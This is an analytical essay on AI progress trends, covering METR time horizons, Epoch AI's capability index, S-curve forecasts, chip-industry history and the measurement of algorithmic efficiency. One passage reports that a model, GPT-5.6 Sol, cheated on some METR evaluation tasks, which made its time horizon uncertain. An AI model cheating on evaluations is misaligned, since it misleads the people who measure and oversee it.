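The bend was not obvious at first. In March 2025, METR found that steady exponential growth fit its data since 2019 much better than a hyperbolic curve did. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that a large increase in reinforcement learning might bring the time horizon to eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached little more than two. Greenblatt concluded that progress that year had been perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps. In January 2026, METR enlarged its set of tasks and found that the doubling time had roughly halved, to about four months for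 models released in 2024 and 2025 and about three months for those from 2025 alone.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler, tests how much measurement error could affect the trend. It repeats METR's analysis but allows for uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons themselves were much less certain. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

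The two results are compatible because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor moves the whole line up or down on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. Only an error that changes with task length can bend the line. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have introduced such an error by giving the harder tasks to stronger people, which the public data cannot rule out. Those tasks would then look shorter than they are, and the time horizon would appear to grow more slowly than it does.

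Errors of this kind are most likely at the top of the scale. METR (2026) reported that the suite it used from January 2026 had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14. None took longer than 30 hours. Cotra pointed out that human times for the long tasks are more often guessed than measured. For Claude Opus 4.6, leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the estimate from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, and METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. The November 2026 update added much longer tasks, but Kinniment and colleagues still say these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

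METR's checks suggest that other reasonable ways of fitting the curve would lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35%, which is too little to remove the acceleration. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months doubles about 6.7 times in two years. Cutting the final value by 35% removes about 0.6 of a doubling and raises the average doubling time to about 4 months, still far below 7 months.

### Did reasoning training cause it?

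The most direct evidence comes from pairs of related models. GPT-4o and o1 have the same pretraining loss, as Kaplan's figures showed, but in late 2024 they scored 129.4 and 142.7 on the ECI. A gain of 13 points would have taken two years at the old rate. DeepSeek built R1 on the same pretrained model as DeepSeek-V3, and R1 scored 139.7 to V3's 133.1. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning therefore raised scores substantially without a better pretrained model. These pairs explain a jump in scores, but a lasting change of slope also requires developers to keep finding such gains.

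The timing fits less well. Epoch AI had earlier fitted a trend with one break to the ECI, choosing the break date that best matched the data. In that fit, growth became 90% faster in April 2024, five months before o1-preview. The same approach put the break in METR's data in October 2024, with growth 40% faster afterwards.

The early date may partly result from the method. Fits like this usually require the two lines to meet, so they cannot represent a jump. If ability jumps in September 2024 and then grows faster, the lines for the periods before and after the jump cross at an earlier date. Epoch AI's two ECI lines are 4.7 points apart at the release of o1-preview, and their slopes differ by about 7.8 points a year, so they cross 0.6 years earlier, in February 2024. A fit that joins the lines could therefore put the bend in spring 2024 even if nothing changed until September.

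However, the scores of individual models suggest that something probably had changed. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and Claude 3 Opus took the record almost a year later with 126.5. The best non-reasoning score then rose to 128.8 with GPT-4o in May 2024, 130.0 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June and 137.6 with GPT-4.5 in February 2025. That is a gain of 11 points in a year, close to the 14 for reasoning models. The non-reasoning line's average of 6 points a year combines a nearly flat year with the fast one that followed.

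This comparison depends heavily on GPT-4's score. Its 90% interval runs from 120.8 to 130.1, and the version that OpenAI released in June 2023 scored only 121.9. If 121.9 is also closer to the March version's true score, the non-reasoning record rose by about 5 points in the first year and 11 in the second. Progress would still have accelerated before o1, but by less. If the higher score is right, GPT-4 was well ahead of other models when it was released, and some of the fast growth in 2024 came from other developers catching up with it and then passing it.

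Reinforcement learning is the obvious candidate for an earlier cause of the faster trend. Epoch AI notes that, within a few months, developers used more reinforcement learning after pretraining, spent more inference compute, and had models write out their reasoning. More reinforcement learning could have improved models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet before any company sold a model that reasoned at length. It would also fit the result on WeirdML, whose conditions developers had little reason to train for. Outsiders can't test this explanation properly, because the companies have not published how much reinforcement learning went into each model. If this explanation is correct, the cause of the faster trend came before o1's release, although "reasoning models" is still a convenient label for the trend.

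Nguyen and Fithian's work suggests another explanation for part of the rise in METR's data. They estimated how difficult each task was for AI and compared this with the time it took people. Difficulty rose steadily with human time over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes, so frontier models had to pass through this easier range to reach the longer horizons of 2025, and progress would have seemed to speed up as they did.

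This can't account for the whole bend. The horizon kept growing quickly after it passed 30 minutes, and the ECI does not use human time. Nguyen and Fithian also found that their estimates of each AI system's underlying ability, once rescaled, almost exactly matched METR's original chart. Their analysis casts more doubt on what a given number of minutes means than on the trend.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises the more basic objection that researchers cannot say whether AI capability is accelerating, because nobody has a scale on which each step represents the same amount of capability. A degree Celsius, by contrast, is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale. A time horizon that goes from 1 to 2, 4 and 8 hours is a straight line on a logarithmic axis and an accelerating curve on an ordinary one, and the data give no reason to prefer either axis.

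The objection is strong against any claim about the ratio of two slopes, including "14 points against 6", but weaker against the jump. In September 2024, o1-mini scored 136.6, while the best earlier model had 130.0, and stretching the axis would not change their order. A change of slope is also more convincing when it appears on scales built in different ways, as it does here, although the ECI and the time horizon both rely heavily on tasks that a program can grade. Climate scientists have a better check, because they can compare a faster rise in surface temperature with the heat gained by the ocean, in units that mean the same thing in every decade.

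### Beyond mathematics and programming

Epoch AI warned that its result might not hold for tasks where correctness is hard to check. METR's update of November 2026 includes some tasks of this kind, chosen for their relevance to AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged that none would be useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

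There has been some progress on these tasks too. METR rated the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. That is hard to reconcile with the finding that no design was useful, unless the bar is well below usefulness or the two statements cover different models. In any case, two verbal ratings a year apart can show that performance improved but not how fast, so they cannot show whether the rate changed in 2024. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

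Data from inside AI companies suggest a large gap between performance on benchmarks and on ordinary work. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models did worse on real tasks from employees than on METR's original suite. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared 80% time horizons on internal work at OpenAI and Google with estimates extrapolated from the ECI and METR's data. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's.

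Internal work could be following the same curve with a delay of about 18 months, since a factor of 33 is about five doublings at 3.6 months each. Naam argues that it is not, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolation implied. Four months is a short period, though, and employees probably give a model different tasks as it improves. If they give it harder work, the measured horizon will grow more slowly than the model's ability.

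METR also found exponential growth in other fields, from very different starting levels. It expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. In some fields, human time may not be a useful measure. Nguyen and Fithian cite a METR study of video understanding and a 2026 study of a broad range of economically relevant tasks, both of which found that how long a task takes people is a poor predictor of whether AI can do it. A doubling time for such work would not be very informative, even with many more years of data.

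## Can a trend outlast the methods behind it?

A trend can continue after its original method stops improving, as long as another method takes over in time. Computer chips kept improving this way for decades on some measures, but not on others. AI has kept improving this way so far, and a forecast from early 2026 that progress would soon level off has done badly.

The case for extrapolating a trend through changes of method is that overall progress can continue even as each method levels off, provided new ones keep arriving. Suppose a new method arrives every two years, and each one makes models ten times as capable before it levels off. After ten years, five methods have raised capability 100,000-fold. A forecaster who extended the overall trend would have been right each time, even though studying only the newest method would have led them to predict a plateau.

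One reason to expect such handovers is that developers move money and researchers to methods that still produce gains. Many technologies supposedly follow an S-curve, in which performance improves slowly, then quickly, then levels off. Sood, James and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, give two explanations from earlier research for the levelling off. A technology may reach its limits of scale or size, or firms may start investing in an alternative. In the second case, the old method stops improving because people have found something better to work on, so its plateau doesn't indicate that overall progress will slow.

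The argument's weak point is that people can only shift their effort to an alternative that exists. In the history of computer chips, engineers kept finding alternatives for one trend but not for another.

### Moore's law and the end of faster clocks

Moore's law describes how the number of transistors on a chip grows over time. Transistors are the tiny switches that do the chip's computing. According to Kogge (2011), in *Introduction to CMOS VLSI Design*, Gordon Moore observed in 1965 that this number had doubled every year and predicted more than 65,000 transistors per chip by 1975. In 1975, only ten years after that observation, Moore changed the doubling time to two years. This greatly reduced the trend's slope, cutting the growth expected over a decade from 1,024-fold to 32-fold.

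The often quoted figure of 18 months came instead from David House, an Intel executive, according to the reference article *Moore's law*. He combined the growing number of transistors with their rising speed to predict how fast chip performance would double. For about three decades, smaller transistors took up less room and switched faster, so engineers could fit more of them on a chip and also raise the clock speed, the number of steps a chip performs per second.

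Faster clocks depended on a relation called Dennard scaling. If engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor to 70% of its former size, it takes up half the area and can switch about 1.4 times as fast. If they also cut the voltage to 70%, each switch uses about a third of the energy, and the power per square millimetre stays the same. If they cannot cut the voltage, the power per square millimetre doubles, and after a few rounds of shrinking the chip overheats.

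Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) describes two limits: engineers had difficulty lowering the voltage below one volt, and the insulating layer in each transistor leaked current once it was less than seven atoms thick. According to KubeDojo's *The Multicore Wall*, Intel's chips reached 2 GHz in 2001, but by 2003 clock speeds were visibly flattening. Early samples of Intel's next single-core design drew about 150 watts at 2.8 GHz, and the company confirmed in May 2004 that it had cancelled the design. In 2005, Intel and its rival AMD both sold desktop chips with two cores, which are processors that work side by side.

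Desktop chips ran at 3 to 4 GHz in 2011, but would have reached 64 GHz if clock speeds had doubled every two years from 2001. The number of transistors kept growing, though. In 2007, manufacturers redesigned the leaking part of the transistor with a new insulator, such as hafnium oxide, and continued to make transistors smaller. They used the extra transistors for more cores.

The same industry, with the same engineers and budgets, therefore kept one trend going but not the other. One difference is that clock speed depended heavily on lowering the voltage, while engineers had several ways to fit more transistors on a chip. AI capability is more like the transistor count in this respect, since developers can improve it through pretraining, reinforcement learning or inference compute. But the growth in transistor counts also became less useful to many buyers, because extra cores help only with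 work that programmers can divide up. If half of a program has to run one step after another, no number of cores can make it more than twice as fast.

Belief in Moore's law probably helped to sustain it. Sood and colleagues cite Moore's own view that the law drove chip companies to invest heavily to reach the predicted performance before their competitors. MBI Deep Dives' *Scaling Law Skepticism* quotes Mark Liu, a former chairman of the chipmaker TSMC, who called the law "shared optimism". A trend sustained partly by belief can last longer than the technology alone would suggest, but it is also vulnerable if investors lose confidence.

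### Cost trends in 62 technologies

Chips could be a special case. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, studied 62 technologies, including chemicals, energy, computer hardware and beer. They had 10 to 39 years of data on each technology's production and inflation-adjusted unit cost. For each past year, they fitted several formulas to the data available up to then and compared the resulting forecasts with what happened next.

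Two of the formulas matter most for AI. Under a general form of Moore's law, cost falls each year by a constant percentage that varies by technology. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a constant percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Computers improved faster than other technologies but followed the same kind of curve. Errors grew with the length of the forecast, but slowly enough for Nagy and colleagues to conclude that technological progress is forecastable.

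The two laws performed alike because production usually grew exponentially, and under exponential growth they are almost impossible to tell apart. Their predictions differ when the growth rate of production changes. Suppose cost falls by 20% with each doubling of total production, and production doubles every three years. Cost then halves about every nine years. If production starts doubling every 18 months, Wright's law predicts that cost will halve in under five years, while Moore's law still predicts about nine. An AI trend plotted against time has the same ambiguity, because spending on AI has grown quickly throughout the record.

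This evidence supports extrapolation only indirectly. Nagy and colleagues required each technology to keep the same unit, such as a transistor or a kilowatt-hour, but production methods could change. A transistor in a modern chip, for example, may perform very differently from an early one sold separately. The researchers did not record when methods changed, so their results cannot show how often a trend continued through such a change.

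### Do technologies follow S-curves at all?

In 2005, the marketing scholars Sood and Tellis reported that technologies improve sporadically, with long periods of no progress and then sudden large gains. Gas-discharge lighting stagnated for so long that arc-discharge lighting overtook it. After almost 20 years, a large improvement put gas discharge back in the lead. Anyone who had taken the stagnation for the top of an S-curve would have written the technology off too early. Similarly, LCD computer screens overtook older cathode-ray tubes in resolution in 1996, fell behind again for a few years and took the lead for good in 2001.

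Sood and colleagues turned this observation into a forecasting model called Step And Wait, which predicts the size of the next improvement and the time until it comes. They recorded the performance of the best product on sale each year for 25 technologies in six markets, such as lighting, printers and batteries. They then predicted the last five years of each series from the earlier data. The table gives the median error for the main approaches without outside information such as the number of competing technologies.

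| Assumption about the next five years | Median error |
|---|---|
| Steps and waits | 0.20 |
| No improvement at all | 0.24 |
| S-curve (three versions) | 0.27–0.31 |
| Exponential growth | 0.45 |

Forecasts of exponential growth were less accurate than forecasts of no further progress, which seems to contradict Nagy and colleagues. The results probably differ because the teams measured different things. The best product on sale stays the same until someone releases a better one, whereas the unit cost across a whole industry averages many small changes. The average wait between improvements also ranged from 15 months for magnetic storage to almost 20 years for incandescent bulbs, so a five-year test often contained no improvement. AI companies release better models several times a year, which makes AI progress more like the gradual change in industry-wide costs. The results still weaken the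 assumption that a method that has stopped improving will not improve again.

### A model with two S-curves

The most direct challenge to extrapolating METR's trend came in February 2026, when Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data were as consistent with a coming plateau as with continued exponential growth. They presented the plateau as a plausible alternative and said they were not trying to make a rigorous forecast.

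In their model, the time horizon of an AI system is the product of two parts:

h = γ₁ × b × (1 + γ₂ × r)

Here b is the ability of the base model, r is the quality of its reasoning training, and both follow S-curves over time. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each part counts. For a model without reasoning training, r is zero and only b matters. Ge and colleagues multiply the parts because reasoning needs a strong base model and makes that model much more useful.

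They also proved a theorem about a simpler version, in which capability is the product of several identically shaped logistic curves. A logistic curve is an S-curve with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−(x − c))). Its turning point is at c, where it has reached half its ceiling and is rising fastest. If the turning points are evenly spaced and at least two units apart, then well before the first one the product grows exponentially. Between the first and the last it keeps growing, but at a falling percentage rate, and after that it levels off.

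Suppose there are three curves, with turning points at 4, 8 and 12. The table shows the growth of their product.

| Interval | Rise in the natural logarithm | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 11.3 | 81,000-fold |
| 4 to 8 | 8.0 | 2,900-fold |
| 8 to 12 | 4.0 | 56-fold |
| 12 to 16 | 0.7 | 2-fold |

At the start, all three curves are growing exponentially, including the two whose turning points are far away. Each adds about 1 to the logarithm per unit of time, so the total rate is close to 3. As each curve levels off, the rate drops by about 1. Steady exponential growth would have produced a rise of about 11 or 12 in every row, but it would have required a new curve whenever an old one levelled off. Progress from a fixed set of methods therefore slows well before the last one is exhausted.

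The theorem and the argument for extrapolating are both correct, but the theorem assumes that the supply of new methods is fixed at the start, while the argument for extrapolating leaves it open. Ge and colleagues acknowledge this, reading METR's forecast as a prediction that breakthroughs will keep coming. They leave it to others to judge whether a breakthrough as large as reasoning is likely.

### What happened after the forecast?

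Ge and colleagues fitted two versions to METR's results for 15 record-setting models, the latest from November 2025. The simpler version, a single S-curve, had its turning point on 6 June 2025. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at its turning point, so the ceiling should be about twice the horizon of models from around that date. *tdko's Shortform* lists horizons of 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, released in July, which imply a ceiling between three and four hours. METR had already added Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, with a horizon of about five hours, which is above that ceiling.

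The two-part version put the turning point for base models on 21 November 2024 and for reasoning on 6 June 2026. Its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, then drops below it. After both turning points, b and r are each at least half of their ceilings, so their product can grow at most fourfold. If GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes had kept doubling every seven months, it would have reached about seven hours by July 2026. The ceiling on the horizon would then be at most about 28 hours, and closer to 14 if base models had almost stopped improving.

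METR's estimates soon exceeded both forecasts. On 20 February 2026, 11 days after the preprint's date, METR published an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. If horizons had kept doubling every seven months from GPT-5's level, they would have reached 12 hours only around the end of the year. METR had moved to a larger set of tasks in January, but that change is unlikely to explain the gap. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 older models on the new tasks, and the results generally fell within the old confidence intervals.

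The measurement closest to the predicted turning point is too uncertain to be of much use. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR assessed in June 2026, cheated on some tasks. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, about 71 hours if METR left those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of these figures robust. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more.

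METR's update of November 2026 added longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. That is about 40 hours, well above the most generous ceiling of 28 hours. A systematic error in the human times, of the kind ErnestScribbler tested, would not explain the gap, because it would shift the ceiling too. An error that affected only the longest tasks could narrow it.

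The plateau has therefore not appeared on tasks that a program can grade. The slower growth that Naam described on OpenAI's internal work looks more like what Ge and colleagues expected, though it covers only a few months and a different kind of task.

Ge and colleagues could reply that their forecast assumed no further breakthroughs. However, no change of method as widely recognised as reasoning models came between February and November 2026. Developers may have made smaller or unpublished advances that together had the same effect. If so, the model is hard to test, because anyone can add another S-curve after each failed forecast. Similarly, people who believe in steady growth can explain a slowdown by saying that the next method is late. Either view becomes testable only when its supporters say in advance what would count as a new method and by when it should arrive.

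*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, also based its forecast on separate components, but used a more specific mechanism. It predicted that the recent fast growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizable share of companies' compute. If that share rises from 1% to 50% over two years while total compute grows fivefold a year, compute for reinforcement learning grows about 35-fold a year. After that, the share can at most double, so compute for reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as total compute. The trend would then slow without reaching a plateau. Growth had not slowed by November 2026, but the forecast also covers 2027.

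### Why a close fit proved little

Ge and colleagues compared the curves by mean squared error, the average squared difference between the predicted and estimated horizons. They measured the differences in working time, evidently in minutes. A lower error means a closer fit, and the single S-curve scored 27, the two-part model 204 and METR's exponential 340.

Squared errors in minutes depend almost entirely on the newest models. GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes, so a curve that predicts 24 seconds is wrong by a factor of ten but misses by only 3.6 minutes. Missing GPT-5's horizon by 20% is an error of 27 minutes, which counts nearly 60 times as much after squaring. METR fits its line to the logarithm of the horizon, where an error of a given percentage counts the same for every model. Comparing squared errors in minutes therefore put METR's line at a disadvantage against the single S-curve,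 which Ge and colleagues had fitted to minimise that measure.

One result in Ge and colleagues' table shows that these scores are weak evidence about the shape of the curve. Their two-part model with exponentials in place of S-curves scored 2,875, more than eight times worse than METR's exponential. But if the reasoning part shrinks to almost nothing, this version becomes an ordinary exponential like METR's, so it could have scored about as well. It did badly only because they had fitted it to a different target, the success or failure of each model on each task.

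Ge and colleagues also scored the curves on the same data they used to fit them, which favours models with more adjustable numbers. The two-part model has six adjustable numbers for its curves, while METR's line has two. Nagy and colleagues ran into this problem in their own study. A formula combining Moore's law with Wright's law fitted the past well, but its errors on later data were so large and inconsistent that they dropped it from the comparison. Ge and colleagues acknowledge both weaknesses and say that METR's study was also scored on its own data.

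The date of the base models' turning point is especially uncertain. Nearly every model in the data after October 2024 was a reasoning model, and for those we can observe only the product of the two parts, base model and reasoning. Slower improvement in base models with faster improvement in reasoning would produce almost the same results as the reverse.

Another reason METR gives for not using S-curves is that the early part of one looks like an exponential. Suppose two S-curves start at one hour and at first double every six months, but one levels off at 100 hours and the other at 1,000. After 18 months, they have reached 7.5 and 7.9 hours. That difference is tiny compared with the uncertainty in METR's estimates, and no existing test could reliably detect it. METR's data therefore could not rule out a ceiling somewhat above the current record.

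### Trends that nobody remembers

People cite Moore's law as a precedent partly because it lasted. Few now cite the trend in clock speeds, which looked just as dependable in 2000. Sood and colleagues found that of their 25 technologies, only fibre optics and wireless data transfer had improved at close to the rate of doubling every 18 months. Even magnetic storage, supposedly governed by its own law of doubling every 13 months, took 28 months to double. Moore remarked in 1995 that people had come to apply his law to almost anything in the semiconductor industry that made a straight line on logarithmic paper, and trends that are named only after they have turned out straight are bound to have an impressive record.

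The same problem, called survivorship bias, affects the data of Nagy and colleagues. They used every suitable series they could find, but each had to contain at least ten years without a gap, which excluded any technology that companies abandoned after eight years. Production rarely fell much in the 62 cases, so the data provide little evidence about what happens when an industry loses interest in a technology.

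How strongly a long record suggests that a trend will continue depends on how much trends differ in durability. Suppose every trend has a 10% chance of breaking in any year. Of 1,000 trends, about 42 survive for 30 years by luck alone, and each of those still has a 10% chance of breaking in the next year. Now suppose that half the trends have a 2% chance of breaking each year and the other half 20%. After ten years, 88% of the survivors are from the more durable half, and the average chance of a break in the next year has fallen from 11% to about 4%. In this case, a long record is evidence that a trend will continue, though weaker evidence than it seems to someone who has forgotten the trends that broke.

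Trends published before anyone knew how they would continue avoid much of this bias. OpenAI's 2018 trend in training compute was far off within three years. METR published its time-horizon trend in March 2025, and growth has since been faster than the original line. Both trends came from people close to the data and were based on a straight line on a logarithmic chart.

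## How much progress comes from better algorithms, and can it be measured?

Better algorithms and data have probably reduced the training compute needed for a given level of performance severalfold each year, but estimates range from about 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year. The estimates differ partly because researchers measure different things and because some improvements save more compute in larger training runs. Capability trends already include most of these gains, so the uncertainty matters mainly to forecasters who ask what would happen if compute grew more slowly.

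### What is a compute-equivalent gain?

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a better algorithm cuts the training compute needed to reach the same performance. "Algorithm" here means everything about training except the amount of compute, including the network design, the training settings and often the data.

Gundlach and colleagues define the gain from a new algorithm as a function of compute. If the old algorithm reaches a given loss with compute C and the new one reaches it with C / f(C), the gain at that scale is f(C). For example, if the old algorithm needs 10²¹ operations and the new one needs 2.5 × 10²⁰, the gain is 4. Multiplying a model's training compute by the gain gives its effective compute, the amount the old algorithm would have needed to match it. Most studies have assumed that f is constant, so an algorithm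 that needs a quarter of the compute in a small run also needs a quarter in a large one.

The most direct way to measure the gain from better algorithms is to retrain old and new models under the same conditions. Hernandez and Brown did this for image recognition in 2020. According to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, they rebuilt 15 popular models and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Efficiency therefore doubled every 16 months, or grew about 1.7-fold a year.

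The result depends on the choice of target. Early models can reach an easy target with a little more compute, which makes better algorithms look less important. An early model might need an enormous amount of compute to reach a hard target, so almost all the improvement then seems to come from algorithms.

### Algorithmic progress as a residual

Retraining a decade of language models at full size would cost too much, so researchers estimate the gain from published results. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, analysed about 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They added time to the formula that links loss to the number of parameters N and the amount of data D:

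L = (A / N^α) × e^(−at) + (B / D^β) × e^(−bt)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and a and b describe how quickly the two parts of the loss shrink when N and D stay the same. After fitting the formula, the team calculated how much N and D would have to grow to lower the loss as much as a year's progress did. They concluded that the compute needed for a given loss had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

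The time terms in this formula capture whatever made later models better than their size and data would predict. No term represents an algorithm, so algorithmic progress is a residual, the part that remains after removing the compute that researchers have counted. Economists measure productivity similarly, as the growth left after subtracting the contributions of capital and labour. *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* argues that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for this residual, because much of it comes from better data.

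Uncounted compute also ends up in the residual. In distillation, for example, developers train a small model to imitate a large one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original model's capabilities and took 3% as much compute to train. Distillation reduced training compute about 33-fold if an analyst counts only the small model's training, but including the large model's training brings the total to 103% of the original compute, which is no saving at all.

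The formula also assumes that every developer has equally good methods at any given time. Anson Ho, who wrote the Epoch AI article and helped lead the 2024 study, now calls this assumption clearly false. Companies with more compute may also have better algorithms, and the effects of the two are hard to separate statistically. Ho accepts an argument by Parker Whitfill that this could bias the estimate in either direction, and that the true growth rate could be up to nine times lower.

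Even without that problem, small differences in the rate become large ones over a decade. Halving every 14 months gives a 380-fold gain in ten years, while halving every 5 months gives 17-million-fold. Gundlach and colleagues use the central estimate of eight months, or 2.83-fold a year, to put the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold. At that rate, a 22,000-fold gain takes slightly less than ten years, and eleven full years would give about 93,000-fold.

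### Taking a Transformer apart

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which inventions had produced the 22,000-fold gain. They began with ablations, experiments that measure how much worse a system performs without one of its components. They trained a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced its modern components with older ones, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss.

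Most of the modern components each saved less than half the compute. Moving a normalisation step earlier in each layer improved efficiency 1.87-fold, a better rule for updating the parameters 1.67-fold, and a newer way of representing word order 1.44-fold. Switching between common learning-rate schedules changed efficiency by less than 5%.

The gains were also smaller in combination. Multiplying all the separate gains, including the switch from an LSTM to a Transformer, predicts a 21.7-fold gain, but the measured total was 7.9-fold. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, which might run worse than the original Model T because the parts do not fit together. The test would therefore exaggerate the modern engine's contribution.

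Some improvements were too difficult to test at this scale, so the team used estimates from other studies for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. Including these raises the small-scale total to about 76-fold, still 290 times smaller than 22,000-fold.

### Gains that grow with compute

Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the missing gain to the Transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM in larger training runs. They measured this advantage after subtracting 1.9 from the loss, their estimate of the part that no model can remove. According to their fitted curves, reducing the remaining loss from 3.4 to 2.5 takes about 100 times more compute with an LSTM but only about 27 times more with a Transformer. Over that range, the Transformer's advantage in compute rose from 7.9-fold to 29-fold.

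They then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023. They calculated a total gain of 3,360-fold, which included the smaller improvements and the 2022 correction to the balance between model size and data.

| Source of the gain | Gain | Logarithm (base 10) | Share of the logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch from the LSTM to the early Transformer | 352-fold | 2.55 | 72% |
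| Chinchilla correction | 3.7-fold | 0.57 | 16% |
| All other improvements included | 2.6-fold | 0.41 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360-fold | 3.53 | 100% |

Because gains multiply, their shares add up only on a logarithmic scale. The first two sources together account for 88% of the logarithm of the total gain. The remaining 12% still matters, since without those improvements the total would be about 1,300-fold instead of 3,360-fold.

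The experiments stopped at about 29 million parameters, so the 352-fold figure depends on extending the LSTM curve to around 100,000 times the compute of the largest LSTM runs. Gundlach and colleagues tested making the difference between the two slopes 25% smaller or larger, with the measured results at 10¹⁶ operations held fixed, and the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The Transformer and the Chinchilla correction still accounted for most of the gain in these tests.

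Better tuning might also make the LSTM's curve steeper and reduce the Transformer's advantage. Researchers spent years learning how to train large Transformers, but few have studied how to scale up LSTMs. The experiments are good evidence that the gain from an algorithm can depend on scale, but weak evidence about how large the gain is at the frontier.

### Progress without invention

If gains grow with compute, measured efficiency can rise for years without anyone inventing anything. In the fitted curves, loss falls with compute to the power 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer. The gain therefore grows as the LSTM's compute to the power 1 − 0.067/0.093, or about 0.3. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year and the gain grows as compute to the power 0.3, measured efficiency rises by a factor of 4.1^0.3, about 1.5, every year. (Measured against the Transformer's own compute, the power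 is nearer 0.4 and the yearly rise about 1.7-fold.)

A slowdown in compute would then also slow "algorithmic progress". If compute growth fell from 4.1-fold to 1.5-fold a year, measured efficiency would rise by only 13% a year (a factor of 1.5^0.3), even if researchers were as inventive as before. A forecaster who expected efficiency to keep rising at the old rate would predict 63-fold growth in effective compute over five years, when it would actually grow 14-fold.

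Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates the size of this effect using figures from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper. As compute grew historically, efficiency doubled about every 7 months. With compute held at 10¹⁸ operations, it would have doubled about every 13 months, and almost all of that gain would have come from the Transformer. Forethought also suggests that the gains from mixture-of-experts models depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues treated the advantage of these models as a constant factor of two, but two other studies put it at 7-fold and 20-fold in large runs and found that it kept growing.

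Algorithmic progress would not necessarily stop if compute stopped growing. Epoch AI points out that capabilities improved over the year before its article without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain by gains that depend on scale. Forethought adds that past progress may be a poor guide in either direction, since larger training runs might reveal improvements that nobody could have noticed in smaller ones.

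Because efficiency gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on which algorithm is the reference. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers trained with more compute each year. The models' efficiency relative to an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, but their efficiency relative to an ordinary Transformer does not grow, assuming they have a constant twofold advantage over it.

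Both answers are correct, but neither gives the rate at which researchers are finding new improvements. The formula for carbon dioxide forcing also needs a reference, the concentration before industrialisation, but changing it shifts every year's forcing by the same amount, so the trend stays the same. In AI, changing the reference can change the measured trend from exponential growth to no growth.

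### Better algorithms or better data?

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tried to separate the effect of better data from that of better models. They took one published model recipe and one public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models on different combinations, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ operations, the newer data gave a 12-fold gain and the newer model recipe gave a 3.7-fold gain.

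Multiplying these gains gives 44-fold, but the 2025 data and recipe together improved efficiency by only 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold in six years. In Gundlach and colleagues' ablations, too, the combined gain was smaller than the separate gains implied.

Patel and Han warn that their experiment probably understates what model research achieved. Much of that research made larger training runs possible, for example by keeping training stable, and may save no compute at sizes that older methods could already handle. The benefit of better data may also shrink as models grow, because a small model has little capacity to spare for useless text, while a large one may do better with more text, even if its average quality is lower.

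Another estimate for small models is much higher. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report that the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Software that makes better use of each chip can shorten training without reducing the number of operations, which may explain part of the difference. This study also used a loss as its target, while the other used benchmark scores.

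### Gains made after pretraining

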